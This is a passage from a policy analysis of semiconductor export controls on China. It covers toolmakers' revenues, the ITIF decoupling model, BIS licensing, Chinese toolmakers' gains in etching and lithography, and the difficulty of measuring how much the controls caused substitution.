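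Supporters can point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries peaceful nuclear technology if they give up weapons. For AI, the equivalent would be access to computing power over the internet. But a country that rents its computing power depends on the goodwill of the government where the data centre is. The American rule of November 2026, which restricts Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power, will not reassure countries in that position. A fairer bargain would guarantee access by treaty and give poorer members a say in who loses it.

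### The tension with export denial

The draft treaty would use export controls mainly against countries that refuse to join. Current American controls target China, which the treaty needs as a founding member.

Denying chipmaking tools to China and limiting AI development worldwide are compatible aims up to a point. The denial has probably meant fewer advanced fabs, which would be easier to inspect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and argues that the existing controls keep that option open. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) includes shared export controls among its measures, but warns that such an agreement seems difficult to protect against a member that later decides to break it.

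Denial also gives China a reason to build its own supply chain, which would be harder to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a covert fab for frontier AI chips, because the plant would be too large and complex. But satellite images don't show how many AI chips a fab makes, and foreign suppliers would have no records to compare with the fab's declarations. ASML knows where every EUV machine is, but if Chinese companies learn to make their own, only they and their government will know where those machines are.

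The MATCH Act's proposed ban on servicing has the same drawback. ASML's engineers visit Chinese fabs and see how the company's immersion machines are working, and a treaty could require the company to share some of what it knows with inspectors. The ban would end those visits, which may slow Chinese production but would also remove foreigners who know where the machines are and what condition they are in.

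Governments that wanted a worldwide limit could instead offer chipmaking tools in return for inspections. A Chinese fab might keep its ASML machines and have them serviced as long as inspectors could count its wafers and track its AI chips to a declared data centre. China would have to accept far more than the escorted visits it now allows American officials, and the United States would have to open its own data centres to Chinese inspectors. If the deal collapsed, China would still have the machines, so people who see China as the main danger prefer to deny it the machines.

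## What broad controls cost and whether they speed up Chinese substitution

Chinese fabs that can't count on getting foreign machines have a reason to buy Chinese ones. Critics of broad controls fear that foreign toolmakers will earn less and cut research, while their Chinese rivals earn more and catch up. Foreign toolmakers' sales in China stayed strong until 2024. Since then, Chinese toolmakers have taken a larger share of their home market, and researchers disagree about how much of that gain the controls caused.

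### What toolmakers have earned and lost

*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a late-2024 paper by Gregory Allen for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared toolmakers' sales in China with their sales elsewhere. The combined Chinese revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster than their other revenue in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure was an estimate). ASML and two Japanese companies, Tokyo Electron and Advantest, also did better in China than elsewhere.

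Allen thinks the most likely explanation for the high sales is that Chinese buyers expected tighter controls and ordered early. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese chipmakers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to "digest" what they already had. High sales in those years are poor evidence that controls are harmless, because fear of the controls produced some of those sales.

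The boom has ended for Japanese toolmakers. Their sales to China fell 12% in the year to March 2026, led by a 20% fall at the three companies that make wafer-processing machines, according to Nikkei figures in 芯智讯's *国产化率四年翻倍，日本半导体设备巨头在华“失速”* (2026). China's share of Tokyo Electron's revenue dropped from a peak of 50% in 2024 to 27% in the first quarter of 2026. Total tool sales in China barely changed, at $49.6 billion in 2024 and $49.3 billion in 2025, so a smaller market does not explain these declines.

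Chinese toolmakers' share of Chinese spending on wafer-processing tools rose from 10% in 2021 to 21% in 2025, according to the research firm MIR. In a $49.3 billion market, those 11 percentage points are worth about $5.4 billion a year. That is a rough upper estimate of the annual sales foreign toolmakers were losing because controls had driven buyers to Chinese rivals, since those rivals would probably have gained some share anyway.

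Demand for AI chips has more than made up for such losses at Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker. Its revenue rose 21% to a record $34.45 billion in the financial year that ended in October 2026, as 권 (2026) reports in *어플라이드, 4분기 매출 104억달러 '역대 최대'…전년比 53%↑*. Its sales of chipmaking systems grew 64% in the last quarter, according to Morningstar's *Applied Materials Sales, Profit Climb on Semiconductor Demand* (2026). The company had expected to lose $600 million to the affiliates rule, about a tenth of its $6 billion increase in revenue.

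Khan predicted in 2021 that fabs elsewhere would eventually buy the tools that China could not. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, similarly told investors in July 2024 that the company forecasts sales from world demand for wafers, regardless of which country makes them. This reasoning works well for advanced chips, which companies outside China are rushing to produce. It is weaker if Chinese fabs replace foreign tools with Chinese ones, because foreign toolmakers then lose the orders even though the wafers still get made.

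Charles Wessner, also of CSIS, warned Congress in April 2026 that controls reduce research as well as sales. "You cut revenue by 20%, you've cut R&D by 20%," he said, according to S&P Global. That would follow if a company's total revenue fell and it always spent the same share of revenue on research. But Applied Materials' total revenue rose. It might have risen further with free access to China, though no company's accounts can show whether it would have.

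Controls can hurt American workers even when they don't hurt American companies. In 2016 the three American toolmakers' sales to China were 1.1 times US exports of such tools to China. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, so roughly two-thirds of what they sold there came from factories in other countries. Industry sources told Allen that much of the shift began as a legal way around rules that covered only exports from American soil. Lam built its largest factory in Malaysia, and KLA and Applied Materials expanded in Singapore. This harm came from controls that were too narrow geographically. The December 2024 foreign direct product rule removed much of the advantage of shipping from Asia, but the factories are still there.

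The MATCH Act would cost ASML more than any control so far. IO+, citing the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, reports that the usual estimate of the loss is $1–1.5 billion in service revenue. The $9 billion estimate for all its Chinese sales is a maximum, because existing foreign-owned fabs would be exempt. Neither figure includes losses from Chinese retaliation. In 2026 China adopted decrees under which foreign companies could face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

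### ITIF's model of full decoupling

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has modelled a much larger break. Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, estimated what would happen if American companies stopped selling chips to China altogether. The model does not cover chipmaking tools. It works like this:

1. World chip sales were $630.5 billion in 2024. Chinese buyers accounted for 24% of them, and American companies supplied 50.7% of what China bought, or about $77 billion. In a full decoupling they lose all of it.
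2. Companies from other countries take over those sales in proportion to their existing world market shares. South Korean companies gain $21 billion, European ones $15 billion, Taiwanese ones $14 billion, Japanese ones $12 billion and Chinese ones $9 billion.
3. American chip companies spend 17.7% of their revenue on research and development. Taking 17.7% of $77 billion gives a cut of about $14 billion, or 24% of their research spending.
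4. The industry has one American job for roughly every $920,000 of revenue, so it loses over 80,000 jobs. Each supports another 5.7 jobs elsewhere in the economy, which adds almost 500,000.

Long also modelled losses of 50%, 25% and 10% of Chinese revenue. In the 10% case, which represents controls on named companies, American firms lose $7.7 billion in sales and over 8,000 jobs. These percentages are assumptions, and the 10% is not based on the effects of an actual Entity List rule.

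The arithmetic is easy to follow, but several assumptions are doubtful. The model assumes that American companies that lose Chinese orders sell nothing extra elsewhere, which is unrealistic for AI chips in 2026, when other customers would take many of them. It also assumes that the United States does not use the foreign direct product rule, so foreign companies can replace American suppliers. Finally, it gives American companies half of China's memory purchases, about $20 billion, although it puts their share of the world memory market at 25%. Long acknowledges that the American share varies by product. The memory assumption does not change the $77 billion total, but it exaggerates South Korea's gain.

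Chinese companies would probably gain more than the model's estimate of $9 billion. The model divides the lost sales by current market share, but the Chinese government would press buyers to choose Chinese chips wherever they could.

The study names no funder. Many of its inputs come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, and the study recommends keeping controls to a minimum. Its $77 billion figure is a fair measure of the sales at stake in a complete break, but it is of little use for estimating the effects of a ban on chipmaking tools or of the AI chip limits, which cover a small part of the chip trade.

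### The work for BIS

BIS received about 38,000 licence applications in the 2023 financial year. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck, and a US official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. The delay was partly due to turmoil at the agency, so it can't be attributed to broad rules alone. A budget increase of $215 million has since been proposed, which is more than the agency's entire 2025 budget of $191 million. Even with more staff in Washington, BIS would need officers abroad to check buyers in person, and by Kevin Wolf's count it had only two for export controls on China.

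A broader rule does not always create more work for BIS. If BIS refused to license any 300 mm tool for China, few companies would apply. The work grows when officials have to decide whether a pump is ordinary, who owns a fab, or what a fab makes. The 245 applications that BIS expected to avoid by suspending the affiliates rule are less than 1% of the 2023 total, but each could have required officials to examine several layers of ownership.

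### How much Chinese toolmakers have gained

The best public figures on market share by type of tool are for the world market. CSET published them for 2019 to 2024, and *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) added 2025. The series has no baseline from before the first major controls, because it begins a year after the United States cut off the Chinese phone maker ZTE and the memory maker Fujian Jinhua in 2018.

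| Type of tool | Chinese share before the October 2022 rule | After it | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | 1.5% (2022) | almost 11% (2023) | 12.6% |
| Etching and cleaning | under 3% (2019) | almost 9% (2024) | 10.2% |
| Deposition | 2% (2019) | 7% (2024) | 9.8% |
| Lithography | near zero (2019) | near zero (2024) | 0.2% |

Polishing tools flatten the wafer between steps and are simpler than most other chipmaking tools. One company, Hwatsing, accounted for nearly all of China's gain in polishing tools. In atomic layer deposition, the most demanding way of depositing films, Chinese companies still had less than 1% of the market in 2024. Their largest gain in 2025 was in ion implanters, where they added 2.8 percentage points after losing share over the previous five years. They lost share in every major category of assembly, testing and packaging tools, which is a weakness for a country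 short of HBM.

The figures rely on what companies report to TechInsights and leave out tools that a conglomerate builds for its own use, such as any machines that Huawei's affiliates make only for their own fabs.

Chinese toolmakers' shares of the world market also understate how much Chinese fabs depend on them, because they sell mostly at home. Estimates of their home market share differ because analysts use two measures. 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, reports that Chinese tools made up about 23% of the market by sales value but 35% by tools installed. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, puts the installed share a year earlier at about 25%. If both measures covered the same machines, the average Chinese machine would cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one. That is plausible because the most expensive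 machines in a fab are lithography machines, which come mainly from ASML.

Chinese substitution is progressing fastest in etching. According to MIR, Chinese companies' share of Chinese spending on etching tools rose from 10% in 2021 to 37% in 2025, while their share of spending on cleaning tools rose only from 23% to 30%. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* likewise reports rapid substitution in etching, deposition and polishing, and slower progress in inspection tools and ion implanters.

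Higher sales have not made China's toolmakers much more profitable. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) examines ten listed companies. Nine of them increased their revenue by between 13.9% and 49.1% in the first half of 2026, but most did not improve their gross margins. The two largest jumps in profit came mainly from items unrelated to selling equipment. Chinese fabs can bargain hard because the market is crowded. Low margins may slow the toolmakers' research, although state money can make up for them.

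Chinese makers of chipmaking tools are growing fast, but they have about a tenth of the world market in their best categories and almost none in lithography. They are still a long way from the "era of Chinese ascendancy" that an essay in American Affairs (2026) declares has arrived.

### China's own lithography machines

Shanghai Aishengna's new immersion machines are China's most important lithography advance of 2026. The state-owned company, founded in August 2023, has absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of SiCarrier. It plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five machines with ASML's 130.

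Reports differ on how far along the first machines are. On 29 July, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that deliveries to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT were expected during 2026 and that the machine needed more testing. A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered all five and that fabs were testing them. Even if DIGITIMES is right, the fabs have yet to show that the machines can print thousands of wafers accurately without frequent stops.

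At 20 machines a year, Aishengna would take about 17 years to match the 343 immersion machines China already has. It will presumably expand, but for the next few years its machines matter more as insurance against a ban on sales or servicing than as a replacement for ASML's.

SMEE says that Chinese suppliers provide more than 90% of the key components in its wafer-processing machines and that these machines are moving into volume production (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). If this is true, a control on parts would affect SMEE less now than it would have a few years ago. But the rest could include a lens or light source that the machine cannot work without.

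China's EUV prototype had not made any chips by August 2026, according to James. Forecasts of when China will have a working machine seem to clash. In September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said China would have advanced lithography by 2030, less than two weeks after Zeiss said a Chinese EUV machine was about 15 years away. TOP创新区研究院's *中国芯片一年卖了2400亿美元，但份额只有6%？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, points out that Huang did not mention EUV, so the two may have meant different machines. It adds that Huang and Zeiss both oppose controls and have businesses to protect. Those interests give Huang a reason to say China will soon manage without foreign suppliers, and Zeiss a reason to say its mirrors are very hard to copy.

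### Two readings from CSIS

CSIS has published opposing accounts of what drove these gains. Allen argues that China was determined to replace foreign tools long before the United States restricted them. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology. A 2015 roadmap for the Made in China 2025 industrial programme set targets for tools, including domestic immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. The toolmaker NAURA received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the main American controls.

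Allen also collected data on research spending by eight listed Chinese toolmakers. Spending grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. One possible explanation is that the first controls, in 2018–2020, made China keener to build its own tools while leaving it free to buy American parts and expertise, and the 2022 rules then took away some of that help. Allen accepts that the data cannot prove this. A temporary surge in imported tools could also have slowed the growth.

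The other account is CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell. They agree that the policy is old but stress that its results were disappointing. The state had spent heavily since 2014, but Chinese fabs still preferred foreign tools because they were better. The controls gave the fabs a reason of their own to buy Chinese tools, since a foreign supplier might be cut off at any time. Fabs then began to work with local toolmakers, which need customers willing to test their machines and report the faults.

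The two accounts can be reconciled, because Allen explains what the government wanted, while Shivakumar and colleagues explain why its customers started to cooperate. Allen's evidence also supports the second explanation. The memory maker YMTC began removing American technology in 2019, before any significant American controls applied to it but after it had seen what happened to ZTE. The effort occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers.

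Shivakumar and colleagues probably overstate the jump in sales, however. They compare a Chinese share of 10–15% before the controls with a rise from 25% to 35% between 2024 and 2025, but the later figures match counts of installed tools, while the earlier ones resemble estimates by value. Measured by value throughout, the share roughly doubled, from about 10% to 21–23%. Whether China beat its 30% target for 2025, as they say it did, also depends on the measure.

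Allen put Chinese toolmakers' share at 9.6% by value in 2023, although another estimate was 15%. If the lower figure is comparable with MIR's 10% for 2021, almost all the growth in share came after 2023. Stockpiling could explain the delay, because Chinese fabs bought so many foreign machines in 2022–2024 that domestic toolmakers' share could not rise much even as their sales grew.

The main disagreement over how broad controls should be is whether a wider ban would increase China's motivation to replace foreign technology. Allen thinks this motivation was already close to its limit by 2022. He concludes that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of a strict policy, including Chinese investment in rivals, but few of its benefits, which is an argument for going further. If Shivakumar and colleagues are right, many fabs still choose foreign tools when they can, and each new restriction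 pushes more of them towards Chinese suppliers.

YMTC's experience gives some support to both. Li (2026) reports in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* that, seven years after it began replacing American tools, the company is aiming for 70% Chinese equipment but still depends on foreign tools for its advanced memory. Even with a strong motive, YMTC has not replaced the machines that are hardest to replace.

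### Designing out American tools and parts

Chinese buyers can replace American tools with tools from other countries as well as Chinese ones. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, another CSIS study, Reinsch and colleagues (2024) argue that unusually broad American controls led China to avoid American toolmakers by developing its own tools and buying more from other countries. A later CSIS study, which Shivakumar and colleagues quote, found that American toolmakers were often still increasing their sales in China but believed they would have grown much faster if customers had not been designing out their tools.

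Events since 2024 have supported the first half of the argument better than the second. Dutch and Japanese sales to restricted Chinese companies rose steeply up to 2024, as Reinsch and colleagues would have expected. But the Japanese companies then lost sales in China even though the Chinese market was not shrinking. Chinese fabs may have used other foreign suppliers only until domestic tools were good enough.

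Foreign toolmakers have the same incentive to use fewer American parts, because doing so can sometimes free them from American jurisdiction under the de minimis rule. Industry sources told Allen that Chinese customers were also requiring toolmakers to keep US citizens out of their supply chains and to ship from outside the United States. One Japanese executive planned to develop two supply chains, one for each bloc.

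Foreign toolmakers can no longer easily escape American jurisdiction by redesigning their machines, since the December 2024 rule can cover a machine because of a single chip, and the MATCH Act would do the same. They might still drop American parts to please Chinese customers or to protect themselves from a future ban on supplying those parts.

### Why nobody can observe the alternative

Measuring how much the controls sped up substitution requires knowing how Chinese toolmakers would have grown without them, and every available comparison for estimating that growth has a serious flaw.

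Comparing sales before and after a rule doesn't isolate the rule's effect, because other things changed as well. China set up a third state chip fund of more than $47 billion. In 2026 a worldwide shortage of tools also sent Chinese fabs to local suppliers, as 이 reports, so part of this year's growth would have happened under any export policy. The controls also influenced the "before" period, because companies such as YMTC were already acting on the fear of future rules.

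Chinese companies have made the least progress in lithography, where the limits are strictest. That seems to favour the controls, but lithography is also the hardest technology to copy, which is why governments restricted it. Allen makes a similar comparison between industries, using solar panels. The United States did not restrict the equipment for making solar cells, and China came to dominate it anyway. Chinese companies can therefore displace foreign ones without being provoked by export controls, but the example does not show how quickly they would have done so in chipmaking tools, which are much more complex.

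Toolmakers know why they lost particular orders, so their accounts are valuable, but they also want looser rules. Comparing what listed and unlisted Chinese fabs buy would be more promising. If listed fabs switched to Chinese tools much faster, that would suggest the restrictions were responsible. But listed fabs tend to be more advanced, and unlisted fabs may switch because they fear being listed next, so the comparison could miss much of the controls' effect.

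All this evidence also comes from years when Chinese fabs could still buy most foreign tools. A country-wide ban would leave them with Chinese machines, second-hand ones or none, so Chinese toolmakers' market share would jump immediately, regardless of how good their tools were. Market share would then be a poor measure of whether China was catching up. Researchers would have to look at which chips the fabs could make with those machines, and at the yield and cost.
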